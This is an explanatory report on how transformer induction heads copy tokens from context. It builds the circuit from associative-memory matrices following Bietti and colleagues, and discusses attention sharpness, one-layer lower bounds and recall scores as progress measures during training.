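# Induction heads built from associative memories, and the order in which their parts are learned

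## Background: copying from context, and matrices that store pairs

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. It predicts what comes next by copying from earlier in the text. If "a b" has already appeared and "a" appears again, the induction head makes "b" more likely. This works for surnames absent from the training data, and for strings of random symbols, because the prediction depends on what followed "a" earlier in the same text.

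Interpretability researchers have studied the circuit since 2021 and can explain almost completely how it works in very small networks. It is harder to explain how training produces it. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) studied this question using a transformer simple enough to analyse one matrix at a time. They argued that each matrix in the circuit works as an associative memory, a method of storing pairs of vectors that dates from the early 1970s, and that gradient descent tends to fill these memories in a particular order.

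### What a transformer computes

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, usually words or pieces of words. In Bietti and colleagues' main experiments, each token is a single character. The model outputs a probability for each possible next token, given the tokens so far.

The network first looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of $d$ numbers written $w_E(z)$ for token $z$. To record token order, it adds a vector $p_t$ that marks position $t$, and the sum $x_t = w_E(z_t) + p_t$ enters the first layer. Each layer computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds it to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes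 it.

Attention is the part that moves information between positions. An attention head working at position $t$ multiplies $x_t$ by a query matrix $W_Q$, and multiplies the vector at each position $s$ up to $t$ by a key matrix $W_K$. The dot product of query and key is the score for position $s$. A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

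$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp\big((W_K x_s)^\top W_Q x_t\big)}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp\big((W_K x_r)^\top W_Q x_t\big)}$$

With these weights, the head averages the vectors $W_V x_s$, where $W_V$ is the value matrix, multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at $t$. Queries and keys determine where the information comes from, and values and outputs determine what the head does with it. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two jobs are separable.

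When all the scores are equal, as they roughly are before training, the softmax gives them equal weights, and the head averages over every position it may see. This is called uniform attention. For the head to focus on one position, that position's score must be much higher than the rest. Among 256 positions, if the others score 0, a position with a score of 1 gets only about 1% of the weight, while one with a score of 10 gets nearly 99%.

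A feed-forward layer follows attention and acts on each position separately. It normally consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Each token $k$ has an unembedding vector $w_U(k)$, whose dot product with the final $x_t$ is the token's logit. A softmax over the logits gives the predicted probabilities. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that assigns equal probability to each of 65 characters has a loss of $\ln 65$, about 4.17.

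### Where the idea of an induction head came from

Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied transformers without feed-forward layers and multiplied out the matrices to see what networks of different depths could compute. With no attention layers, a model uses only the current token, so it can at most learn bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows each other token. For example, it can learn that "Obama" is likely after "Barack". One attention layer adds rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, then C is more likely". Many heads in the one-layer models used most of their capacity for copying, but they copied a token only to places where general statistics already made it plausible.

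The limitation comes from how one layer computes its attention scores. When a appears for the second time, the head should attend to the position of b. But the score for that position depends on b's embedding and position, and neither indicates that a came just before. A second layer solves this problem. A head in the first layer attends one step back and copies the previous token into each position, so the position of b also contains a copy of a. A head in the second layer can then match the current a against these copies, attend to b, and copy b into the prediction.

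Elhage and colleagues tested the theory on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Nothing the model had learned about ordinary text could help with this sequence, but the heads still attended to the positions predicted by the theory.

Less than three months later, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by that behaviour alone: on a repeated random sequence, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and makes the model more likely to predict it next. The name is an analogy with inductive reasoning, since token B followed token A before and so may follow it again. Strictly, the name applies only to the second-layer head, but people also use it for the whole two-head circuit.

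Olsson and colleagues also hypothesized that a looser form of the same matching accounts for most in-context learning, which is the improvement in a model's predictions as the preceding text gets longer. They rated their evidence for this as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but medium and correlational in large models. This hypothesis is much bolder than their claim about copying, which does not depend on it.

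### Storing pairs in a matrix

Suppose a network has to store the fact that France goes with Paris and Japan with Tokyo, an example from *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026). Give each country a vector $u$ and each capital a vector $v$. The outer product $v u^\top$ is the $d \times d$ matrix whose entry in row $r$ and column $c$ is $v_r u_c$. Multiplying it by $u$ gives $v (u^\top u)$, which is $v$ again if $u$ has length 1. To store many pairs, add up their outer products. The psychologists' and engineers' versions of this go back to 1972, when Teuvo Kohonen and several others published models of it. In the general form that *Birth of a Transformer* uses, each pair also has a weight:

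$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top$$

If the $u$ vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the same is true of the $v$ vectors, then $v_j^\top W u_i$ is exactly $\alpha_{ij}$, so anyone who knows the vectors can recover every $\alpha_{ij}$ from $W$.

A space of 128 dimensions has room for only 128 exactly orthogonal vectors, and a model with 65 characters and 256 positions needs 321 for its inputs alone. The space can hold far more vectors that are nearly orthogonal, and random vectors usually are. If each entry of a $d$-dimensional vector is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/d$, the vector's squared length is a sum of $d$ terms that each average $1/d$, so it is close to 1. The dot product of two different vectors is a sum of $d$ terms with mean 0 and variance $1/d^2$, so it has mean 0 and a standard deviation of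 $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is about 0.09 at $d = 128$.

Near-orthogonality leaves a small error in every lookup, and the errors add up. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) calculated the total for $n$ pairs of weight 1 in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*. The right partner scores about 1. A wrong partner's score consists of two single overlaps of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, plus cross-talk from all the other stored pairs, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{n}/d$. For 65 pairs in 128 dimensions, the cross-talk is about 0.06, a little less than one of the single overlaps, and both are far below the right partner's score.

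Storing more pairs makes recall harder because the right partner must outscore every competitor, and the largest of many small random errors can be several times the typical one. Barnfield and colleagues proved that the plain sum of outer products recalls every pair, with high probability, once $d^2$ exceeds $8n \ln n$. A better-chosen matrix needs only $2n \ln n$, and below that no matrix succeeds. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) reaches the same limit through a simplified model. It also explains that the best matrix outperforms the plain sum by raising each correct score just above the level the strongest competitor reaches, rather than using capacity on larger margins.

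These results tighten a bound from *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024), which put the number of pairs a matrix can store at the number of its entries, up to logarithmic factors.

The thresholds hold in the limit of large $n$ and $d$, so they are a rough guide for a small model, but Bietti and colleagues' network meets them. With $d = 128$, the ratio $d^2/(n \ln n)$ is about 60 for 65 character pairs. For the 255 pairs of neighbouring positions in a sequence of 256, it is between 11 and 12, much closer to the 8 that the plain sum requires.

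### Sums of vectors, and remapping

The input to a matrix inside a transformer is almost always the residual stream, which is the sum of everything written to it so far. Because matrix multiplication is linear, $W(x + y) = Wx + Wy$, so the matrix acts on each part of the sum separately. Suppose $W$ stores pairs of positions and its input is $w_E(z_t) + p_t$, a token embedding plus a position embedding. The output is the stored partner of $p_t$ plus a term close to noise, because the token embedding overlaps only slightly with any stored position. A matrix can therefore respond to one part of the stream with very little interference from the rest, even if the network doesn't keep the parts in separate coordinates.

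This fails if the stream contains two things of the same kind. After a first-layer head copies the previous token into the current position, that position holds information about two characters. If both were stored as ordinary embeddings, a later matrix could not distinguish "the character here is t" from "the character before this one was t".

Remapping, which means multiplying a vector by a fixed random matrix, solves this problem. Let $W_0$ have independent normal entries with variance $1/d$. Then $W_0 x$ has about the same length as $x$, while the overlap $x^\top W_0 x$ is again only of order $1/\sqrt{d}$. Vectors that were nearly orthogonal remain so after remapping. Every character therefore gets a second code, nearly orthogonal to its first and to the codes of all other characters, and a memory can store pairs that involve one code but not the other. An attention head's value and output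 matrices start out random, so the head remaps whatever it copies even before training.

### Why a gradient step writes outer products

So far the associative memory is a way of building a matrix by hand. Bietti and colleagues' first lemma connects it to training. Consider one matrix $W$ between fixed embeddings and fixed unembeddings, with $z$ as the input token and $y$ as the token to predict. The logit for token $k$ is

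$$\xi_k = w_U(k)^\top W\, w_E(z)$$

The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $\xi_k$ is the predicted probability of $k$ minus 1 if $k$ is the right answer, and just the predicted probability if it is not. The derivative of $\xi_k$ with respect to $W$ is the outer product $w_U(k)\, w_E(z)^\top$. Multiplying the two by the chain rule and averaging over the data, a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the matrix by

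$$\Delta W = \eta \sum_{z,k} p(z)\,\big(p(k \mid z) - \hat p(k \mid z)\big)\, w_U(k)\, w_E(z)^\top$$

Here $p(z)$ is how often the input $z$ occurs, $p(k \mid z)$ is the true probability that $k$ follows it, and $\hat p(k \mid z)$ is the model's prediction. The outer product for each pair of tokens is weighted by the true probability minus the predicted one, multiplied by $p(z)$. The step therefore strengthens pairs whose probability the model underestimates and weakens those whose probability it overestimates, and a pair stops changing once the prediction is right.

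A single gradient step can be enough to store the pairs. Suppose $W$ starts at zero, the $N$ inputs are equally common, and each has one correct partner. The initial prediction is $1/N$ for every output, so the first step gives each correct pair a weight of $(\eta/N)(1 - 1/N)$ and each wrong pair a weight of $-\eta/N^2$. With 65 tokens, a correct pair's weight is 64 times as large as a wrong pair's and has the opposite sign. The matrix then ranks the correct partner highest for nearly every input, with some errors caused by imperfect orthogonality. Its predicted probabilities may still be close to uniform if the step was small.

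This holds even when $W$ is not near zero. Later steps add more outer products of the same vectors, so throughout training $W$ equals its initial value plus $\sum \alpha_{ij} v_j u_i^\top$, where each $\alpha_{ij}$ is an accumulated prediction error. This also requires fixed embeddings, because if they changed during training, the old outer products would be built from vectors the model no longer uses.

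*When and How Does Muon Precondition?* (2026) derives the same gradient and then applies Muon, a newer optimizer that evens out the strengths of the different directions in a gradient before taking the step. With exactly orthonormal embeddings, the update is still a weighted sum of outer products of the same vectors, and only the weights change. Plain gradient descent gives a common input a proportionally larger weight than a rare one, and Muon largely removes that difference.

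### The training task

To study copying, Bietti and colleagues needed data in which some tokens are predictable only from the current sequence and others only from general statistics. They took the general statistics from tiny Shakespeare, a file of plays that Andrej Karpathy compiled for a 2015 blog post on text generation. It has 65 distinct characters, counting capitals, punctuation, the space and the line break. They used it to estimate how often each character starts a sequence and how often it follows any given character.

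The task adds $K$ trigger tokens. For each training sequence, the generator draws an output token for every trigger, then writes the sequence one character at a time. After an ordinary character, it draws the next from the Shakespeare statistics, so "h" often follows "t". After a trigger, it always writes that trigger's output token. If "e" is a trigger with output "Q", every "e" in that sequence is followed by "Q", but in the next sequence the output for "e" may be "m".

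In one version of the task, the triggers stay the same across sequences and only their outputs change. In the other, the generator also redraws the triggers for each sequence. The second version is harder in one respect, because no character is always a trigger. When "e" appears again, the character that followed it last time may have been its output token or an ordinary draw from the Shakespeare statistics.

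The first time a trigger appears in a sequence, the model has nothing to copy from, so Bietti and colleagues measured in-context accuracy, which is the accuracy on output tokens from the trigger's second occurrence onwards. A one-layer transformer reached about 55%. Output tokens appear in a sequence more often than the Shakespeare statistics would suggest, so favouring characters that are unusually frequent in the context is probably a decent guess. Two-layer transformers reached 95 to 99%, in line with Elhage and colleagues' finding that induction heads need two layers.

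### Which matrices learn

Training an ordinary two-layer transformer changes all of its matrices at once, which makes it hard to interpret any one matrix as a memory because the vectors it stores keep changing. Bietti and colleagues therefore froze most of the network. Their simplified model has one attention head per layer, no feed-forward layer after the first head, and a single matrix $W_F$ instead of a feed-forward layer after the second. Superscripts indicate the layer.

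| Part | Role | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| $w_E$, $p_t$, $w_U$ | Token embeddings, position embeddings, unembeddings | Frozen at random values |
| $W_Q^1$, $W_Q^2$ | Query matrices | Frozen at the identity |
| $W_V^1$, $W_O^1$ | First layer's value and output matrices | Frozen at random values |
| $W_V^2$ | Second layer's value matrix | Frozen at random values |
| $W_K^1$ | Previous-token memory: pairs each position with the one before it | Trained |
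| $W_K^2$ | Matching memory: pairs a token with the first layer's copy of the same token | Trained |
| $W_O^2$ | Output memory: turns the attended token into a prediction of that token | Trained |
| $W_F$ | Global bigram memory: stores how often each token follows each other token | Trained |

Freezing so many matrices limits the model less than one might expect. Attention scores depend only on the product of the key and query matrices, so with the query matrix fixed at the identity, the key matrix can still represent any score that the pair could. It then acts as a single key-query matrix. The frozen value matrices and the first layer's frozen output matrix only have to remap their inputs, which random matrices already do.

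The experiments on this model used vectors of 128 dimensions and batches of 512 newly generated sequences, each 256 characters long. Each of the four trained matrices is 128 by 128, for a total of 65,536 trained numbers.

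## How three memories combine to copy a token

The simplified model can copy if three of its matrices store the right pairs, and *Birth of a Transformer* gives a formula for each. The previous-token memory has one term for every position from the second onwards:

$$W_K^1 = \sum_{t \ge 2} p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top$$

The matching memory has one term for each token in $Q$, the set of tokens that can be triggers:

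$$W_K^2 = \sum_{k \in Q} w_E(k)\, w_1(k)^\top$$

Here $w_1(k) = W_O^1 W_V^1 w_E(k)$ is the first layer's transformed copy of token $k$'s embedding. $Q$ contains only the few trigger tokens if the triggers are fixed, and every character that might be drawn as a trigger if they are random.

The output memory covers all $N$ characters, since any of them can be an output token:

$$W_O^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_U(j)\,\big(W_V^2\, w_E(j)\big)^\top$$

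One of the three memories takes a token that the second layer has remapped and returns that token's unembedding vector. The fourth trained matrix, which stores the global bigrams, is not used for copying.

The order of the two vectors in each pair matters. The query matrices are fixed at the identity, so the attention score from position $t$ to position $s$ is $x_t^\top W_K\, x_s$, with the query on the left and the key on the right. The rest of this report keeps that order. The paper's appendix reverses it, so its key-query matrices are the transposes of the ones here and store the same pairs.

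### Following "c a b d a" through the two layers

Suppose the model has read "c a b d a", where "a" is a trigger with output "b", so the next token should be "b". Assume for now that attention is sharp, so that each head puts all its weight on the position with the highest score.

Position 3 starts with $w_E(b) + p_3$. In the first layer, its query contains $p_3$, which the previous-token memory pairs with $p_2$. Position 2 therefore scores about 1, and the other visible positions score about 0. The token embeddings add only a little noise, because that memory stores no pairs involving them. The head then copies $w_E(a) + p_2$ from position 2, and the frozen value and output matrices remap it. Position 3 now holds b as its own token and $w_1(a)$ as a record of the token before it. It also holds a remapped $p_2$, which no later matrix uses.

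The same thing happens at every position at once:

| Position | Holds at the start | First layer adds | Score from the final "a" in the second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $w_E(c) + p_1$ | $w_1(c)$, from itself | 0 |
| 2 | $w_E(a) + p_2$ | $w_1(c)$ | 0 |
| 3 | $w_E(b) + p_3$ | $w_1(a)$ | 1 |
| 4 | $w_E(d) + p_4$ | $w_1(b)$ | 0 |
| 5 | $w_E(a) + p_5$ | $w_1(d)$ | 0 |

In the second layer, only the last position matters for the prediction. Its query contains $w_E(a)$, which the matching memory pairs with $w_1(a)$. Only position 3 holds $w_1(a)$, so the head attends there. If the first layer had copied $w_E(a)$ without remapping it to $w_1(a)$, the final "a" would have matched positions 2, 3 and 5 equally, and two of those three hold an "a".

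The head multiplies everything at position 3 by $W_V^2$, giving the sum of a remapped b, a remapped $p_3$ and a remapped $w_1(a)$. Of these, the output memory stores an association only for the remapped b, which it maps to $w_U(b)$. Adding $w_U(b)$ to the last position raises the logit of b by about 1 and leaves the other logits near 0, so b has the highest logit.

The pair "a, b" exists only in the residual stream at position 3, where the first layer put it. None of the three matrices contains the pair, so the same weights would predict m if given "c a m d a".

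The first position is an exception because it has no predecessor. The sum for $W_K^1$ starts at $t = 2$, so the matrix stores nothing for $p_1$. But softmax weights must add up to 1, and position 1 can attend only to itself, so it copies its own token. It then holds both $w_E(c)$ and $w_1(c)$, as if another "c" had come before it.

This is harmless in "c a b d a" but causes an error in "a b d a", where the final "a" matches both position 2, which holds "b", and position 1, which holds "a". The head attends equally to both positions, so the two tokens tie. Wang and Sato (2024), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, include this false match in their formula for the model's logits. If the sequence starts with "a" and "b" has followed "a" $f$ times, "b" gets $f/(f+1)$ of the attention and "a" gets the rest. The error is therefore largest when "b" has followed "a" only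 once.

This is a design for a network, and training might find a different one. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) looked for the design in a standard two-layer attention-only transformer with separate query and key matrices. They trained it to recall which label followed a given item earlier in the sequence, then multiplied out its weights to see how strongly each token or position was linked to every other. In the first layer, the dominant links were from each position to the previous one. In the second, they were from each token to the first layer's copy of the same token, and at the output, from each retrieved token to itself. These are the same pairs as in the three sums above.

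*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) found the same division of labour in a trained two-layer model that had to estimate how often each state follows another. The first layer attended to the previous state, and the second attended to the positions after earlier occurrences of the current state.

### How strong the stored pairs must be

The trace assumed sharp attention, but the weights as written don't produce it. Every stored pair has strength 1, and a softmax barely distinguishes a score of 1 from a score of 0. Among $n$ positions, a perfect match gets a share of

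$$\frac{e}{e + n - 1}$$

which is about 40% for 5 positions and about 1% for 256.

In "c a b d a" this is enough to make the prediction wrong. At strength 1, position 3 puts only 58% of its first-layer attention on position 2, so it holds a weakened copy of "a". Positions 2, 4 and 5 also pick up traces of "a", because their attention spreads over every position they can attend to. In the second layer, position 3 still gets more weight than any other position, at 27%. But positions 2 and 5 both hold the token "a" and together get 40%, so the model predicts "a".

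The solution is to multiply both key-query matrices by a constant, as Bietti and colleagues point out. If the constant is $\beta$, every score is $\beta$ times as large. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, a perfect match then gets $e^\beta$ times the weight of an unrelated position, where before it got only $e$ times as much. With exactly orthogonal vectors, the example works out as follows:

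| Strength of both key-query matrices | First layer: weight position 3 gives to "a" | Second layer: weight on "b" | Second layer: weight on the two "a"s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 27% | 40% |
| 2 | 79% | 50% | 28% |
| 5 | 99% | 97% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 99.98% | 0.01% |

For a match to get 99% of the attention among $n$ positions, $e^\beta$ has to equal $99(n-1)$, so

$$\beta = \ln\big(99\,(n-1)\big)$$

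The required strength grows with the logarithm of the length, from 6.0 for 5 positions to 10.1 for 256 and only 18.4 for a million.

Scaling up only the second matrix would be a poor substitute. The second layer scores a position by multiplying the matrix's strength by the fraction of a copy of the trigger that the position holds. Suppose the first layer stays at strength 1 and "b" is at position 200, just after the first "a". Then position 200 holds 1.3% of a copy of "a", and its neighbours hold about 0.5%. The matching memory would need a strength of more than a thousand to turn such a small difference into sharp attention.

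A larger $\beta$ also multiplies the errors from imperfect orthogonality. In 128 dimensions, the hand-built matrices therefore need a $\beta$ above the ideal value of about 10, and no value of $\beta$ helps at a position where an error makes a wrong score higher than the right one.

The output memory can be scaled too, and Wang and Sato give each of the three matrices its own factor. The strength of the output memory determines how confidently the model copies a token, while the strength of the key-query matrices largely determines whether it copies the right one. Suppose attention is perfectly sharp and the output memory has strength 1. The logit of b is then about 1, and the other 64 characters have logits near 0. The top prediction is already correct, but its probability is only $e/(e+64)$, or about 4%. To reach 99%, the logit would have to be about 8.8.

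### Why one attention layer falls short

Without an earlier layer to record the previous token, nothing at the position of "b" shows that "a" came before it. A single layer that matched tokens would attend from the final "a" to the earlier "a" and copy that. If it matched positions instead, it could attend a fixed distance back, but the distance to "b" varies between sequences.

Bietti and colleagues found that a one-layer model stayed at about 55% in-context accuracy, while a two-layer model reached over 99% with fixed triggers and 95% with random ones. The attention patterns suggest why random triggers are harder. With fixed triggers, the second-layer head was active only for the triggers it had been trained on, whereas with random triggers it was active for every repeated token, so the model still had to select between the copied token and the prediction from general statistics.

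Could a better one-layer model close the gap? Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that it would have to be very large. They define the task as returning the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current one. For a model with $h$ heads, vectors of $m$ dimensions and $p$ bits of precision per number, they showed that

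$$h\,m\,p = \Omega(n)$$

In words, the product of the three has to grow at least in proportion to the sequence length $n$.

The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, $f_1, \dots, f_k$, and Bob has an index $i^*$. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then state the value of $f_{i^*}$. Alice doesn't know which bit Bob needs, so her message must contain at least $k$ bits of information.

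Now let the two of them build the sequence

$$e_1, f_1, e_2, f_2, \dots, e_k, f_k, ?$$

where Bob chooses the $e$ tokens. Bob sets $e_{i^*}$ to "?" and all the others to 0. The last token is "?", and the only earlier "?" comes just before $f_{i^*}$, so a model that solves the copying task will output exactly the bit Bob needs.

In a one-layer model, the key and value at each position depend only on that position and its own token. Alice can therefore compute the contribution of all the $f$ tokens without knowing $i^*$. For each head, she sends Bob a weighted average, which is a vector of $m$ numbers, and one more number for the total weight. Bob adds the contribution of the $e$ tokens and computes the answer. The message has a length proportional to $hmp$ and has to carry $k = (n-1)/2$ bits, which gives the bound.

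This argument fails with a second layer. After one round of attention, the vector at the position of $f_i$ can include a copy of $e_i$, which depends on Bob's index, so Alice can no longer compute her share alone. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and dimensions is enough, and the precision needs to grow only with $\log n$, provided there are no more token types than positions. Sanford and colleagues call the one-layer model exponentially larger in this sense. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), which collects hand-built transformer constructions, cites the bound to explain why its induction heads need more than one layer.

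But the bound doesn't explain the 55%. A single head with 128 dimensions and 32-bit numbers has $hmp = 4{,}096$, while a sequence of 257 tokens encodes only 128 bits, so the theorem doesn't rule out a one-layer solution at that length. The theorem also allows any function for computing queries, keys, values and the final output, whereas a real attention layer has to use matrices. Bietti and colleagues suggest the gap may come from the difficulty of modelling three-way interactions with one attention layer. That seems more likely here, since copying depends on the current token, the candidate token and the candidate's neighbour together.

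### Two single-head layers are enough

Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, proved the positive side for two layers. Their Theorem 3.1 concerns a smoothed version of copying. Given token vectors $x_1, \dots, x_L$, the target output is

$$\sum_{s=2}^{L-1} a_s\, x_s, \qquad a_s \propto \exp\big(x_L^\top W^\star x_{s-1}\big)$$

where the weights $a_s$ add up to 1. Each token $x_s$ counts according to how well its predecessor matches the current token, as measured by a fixed matrix $W^\star$. Unlike Sanford and colleagues' task, this target averages over all earlier matches and doesn't single out the most recent.

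The theorem states that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no feed-forward layers can approximate this target with an error of at most $C e^{-p}$, where $C$ is a constant and $p$ is an adjustable parameter in the first layer. The bound is the same for every sequence length.

The length doesn't matter because of how the first layer finds the previous token. It uses relative positions and scores each token only by its distance: 0 for the previous token, $-p$ for the one before that, then $-2p$, and so on. The softmax weights shrink by a factor of $e^{-p}$ at each step back, so all the earlier tokens together get at most $e^{-p}$ of the attention, however many there are. Setting $p$ to 4.6 gives the previous token about 99% or more in a text of any length. In Bietti and colleagues' construction, by contrast, every wrong position scores 0, so each extra position takes a little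 more attention from the right one.

The network in the proof also uses vectors twice as wide as the tokens, so it can keep the current and previous tokens in separate coordinates and needs no remapping. Like the matching and output memories, its second layer then compares the current token with each stored predecessor and copies the token stored with the best match.

The theorem's guarantee for texts of any length covers only the distance between the transformer and the target, which contains its own softmax. If $W^\star$ stays fixed while the text gets longer, the target spreads its attention over more tokens, and the transformer does the same. Copying one token cleanly from a longer text therefore requires a larger $W^\star$, for the same reason that the matching memory needs a larger $\beta$.

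*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proved that two layers with one head each can also match on the last $k$ tokens, not just the last one, for any $k$, if the network has feed-forward layers and layer normalization. The best earlier construction with one head per layer needed three layers. The two-layer constructions rely on position information. Wang and Sato's construction for a transformer without any positional encoding uses three layers.

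## Recall scores: measuring what each matrix has stored

The three sums in the previous section describe a finished circuit. To find out when each matrix acquires its pairs, Bietti and colleagues used the recall score, which is the share of intended pairs for which a matrix ranks the right partner highest. It can be computed for each matrix separately, at any point in training.

### How the score works

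Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the list of pairs that a matrix should store, each consisting of an input vector $u_i$ and its partner $v_j$. The recall score of a matrix $W$ is

$$R(W) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|} \sum_{(i,j) \in \mathcal{M}} \mathbb{1}\Big\{ \arg\max_{j'} \; v_{j'}^\top W u_i = j \Big\}$$

The recall score $R$ is the fraction of pairs for which $W$ picks out the right partner. A pair counts as correct if, among all candidate partners, the right one has the largest dot product with $W$ times the input vector. Computing $R$ requires only the weights and the fixed embeddings, so the model doesn't have to process any text.

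| Memory | Input | Candidates | Right answer | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token memory, $W_K^1$ | $p_t$, for each position from 2 to 256 | All 256 position vectors | $p_{t-1}$ | 1/256, or 0.39% |
| Matching memory, $W_K^2$ | $w_E(k)$, for each possible trigger | The first layer's copies of all 65 characters | $w_1(k)$ | 1/65, or 1.5% |
| Output memory, $W_O^2$ | $W_V^2 w_E(j)$, for each character | All 65 unembedding vectors | $w_U(j)$ | 1/65, or 1.5% |

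The chance level is the expected score of a random matrix, for which every candidate is equally likely to come first.

For the two key-query matrices, the table takes the query as the input and ranks the keys, because a softmax also compares keys for a fixed query. Wang and Sato write out the previous-token score in this direction. The general formula, applied literally to the sums in *Birth of a Transformer*, instead ranks queries for a fixed key. The two versions agree on any pair whose entry is the largest in both its row and its column. Both rank all 256 positions, although a head can't attend to later ones, so a pair can fail the test because of a competitor that would never affect the model's behaviour.

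### A separate measure for the global bigram memory

The recall score doesn't suit the feed-forward matrix $W_F$, because an ordinary character has no single right successor. After "t" may come "h", "o" or a space, and $W_F$ has to give each of them the right probability. Bietti and colleagues therefore compared whole distributions, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the next character, it is

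$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_j p_j \ln \frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose two characters each follow "x" half the time, and a model gives each a probability of 40%. The divergence of the true distribution from the model's is then $\ln(0.5/0.4)$, about 0.22. If the model spread its probability evenly over all 65 characters, the divergence would be $\ln(65/2)$, about 3.5.

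The measure for $W_F$ averages the divergence over all $N$ characters:

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} D\Big( \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U W_F\, w_E(k)\big) \,\Big\|\, \pi_b(\cdot \mid k) \Big)$$

Here the rows of $W_U$ are the unembedding vectors, and $\pi_b(\cdot \mid k)$ is the true distribution of what follows $k$ in the Shakespeare data. Lower values are better.

As written, the formula puts the model's distribution first. This gives an infinite result, because many pairs of characters never occur in the plays, while a softmax gives every pair some probability. The result becomes finite if we put a small floor under the true probabilities or swap the order. The swapped version is the amount by which the model's cross-entropy loss after $k$ exceeds the lowest loss any model could reach. An untrained $W_F$ gives every character about the same probability, so this excess starts at 4.17 minus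 the entropy of the true distribution, and is highest for characters with very predictable successors.

The KL measure and the recall score both give every item equal weight, so "Z" counts as much as "e" despite being far rarer. A matrix that has learned only the common characters can therefore have a mediocre score and still handle most of the text.

### What the scores add to loss and accuracy

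Copying needs all three matrices, so accuracy can stay low while each is still storing its pairs. A rough model assumes that attention is sharp and the three matrices fail independently. In this model, one copy in eight succeeds when each matrix has stored half of its pairs, and 73% succeed when each has stored 90%.

The output memory can get much further ahead of the model's predictions. Under uniform attention, even a perfect output memory can only favour the characters that appear most often in the context. When Bietti and colleagues trained this matrix alone, it learned the right pairs while the model's predictions remained poor, so loss and accuracy would have given little sign that part of the circuit was already in place.

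Recall scores serve as progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly, move before a sudden change in behaviour, and have a causal link to that change. Nanda, Chan and colleagues took the term from Boaz Barak and colleagues for their 2023 paper, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*.

Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113 from 30% of the possible sums. It soon fitted its training examples, but it took about 10,000 passes through the data to get the remaining sums right. This delayed generalization is called grokking. They found that the finished network represented numbers as waves of five frequencies. They then removed those frequencies from the outputs of earlier versions of the network and measured the loss on the training data. This "excluded loss" rose between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while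 the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The network gradually came to rely on the five frequencies, starting long before its test accuracy jumped.

Excluded loss is stronger evidence than a recall score in one respect, because it measures how much worse the predictions get without the mechanism. A recall score shows only that the weights contain the pairs, which the model may not be using yet.

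The two measures also share some weaknesses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. A measure built this way can miss a temporary mechanism that training later discards. Nanda and colleagues wrote that their measures were specific to small networks on one task, and that they had no theory for predicting when the jump would come. A recall score of 60% doesn't indicate how many training steps remain either.

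### What a high score can hide

The recall score depends only on which candidate ranks first, not on how far ahead it is. Suppose that for every position the right partner scores 0.1 more than the other 255 candidates, which are all tied. The previous-token memory then has a recall score of 100%, but each right partner gets only 0.43% of the attention, compared with 0.39% under uniform attention. A lead of 10 would be enough for sharp attention, but the recall score would still be 100%.

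Barnfield and colleagues call the criterion behind the score top-1 retrieval, and note that it corresponds to the limit in which softmax attention becomes completely sharp. Only the ranking matters in that limit, but a network early in training is far from it. The criterion also treats a right partner in second place the same as one in last place. Their alternative, the tail-average margin, subtracts the average score of the $k$ strongest competitors from the right partner's score. A positive margin guarantees that the right partner is among the top $k$, which may be good enough if later layers can narrow the choice.

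The average can also hide which pairs are weak. Bietti and colleagues trained a model with three random triggers per sequence and plotted the score of every input with every candidate, giving 4,225 scores for each of the two token memories and about 65,000 for the previous-token memory, which stores positions. The correct pairs form the diagonal of each plot, and the diagonal stands out in all three. It is nearly even in the output memory, as expected when the generator draws output tokens uniformly. In the previous-token memory, it gets weaker at late positions. In the matching memory, it is weaker for some triggers, apparently capital letters, which are rarer in the data and so drawn less often as triggers.

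These differences matter for attention even if every pair passes the test. A lead of 5 over 255 tied competitors, for example, gives the right position only 37% of the attention.

If an entry is weak enough, the pair fails the test. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* uses the same criterion to count the items a single memory stores in one step of gradient descent when some items are more common than others. A rare item's entry is proportional to its frequency, while the interference from a common item is about that item's frequency divided by $\sqrt{d}$. So in 128 dimensions, an item much less than a tenth as common as the most frequent ones is likely to be lost.

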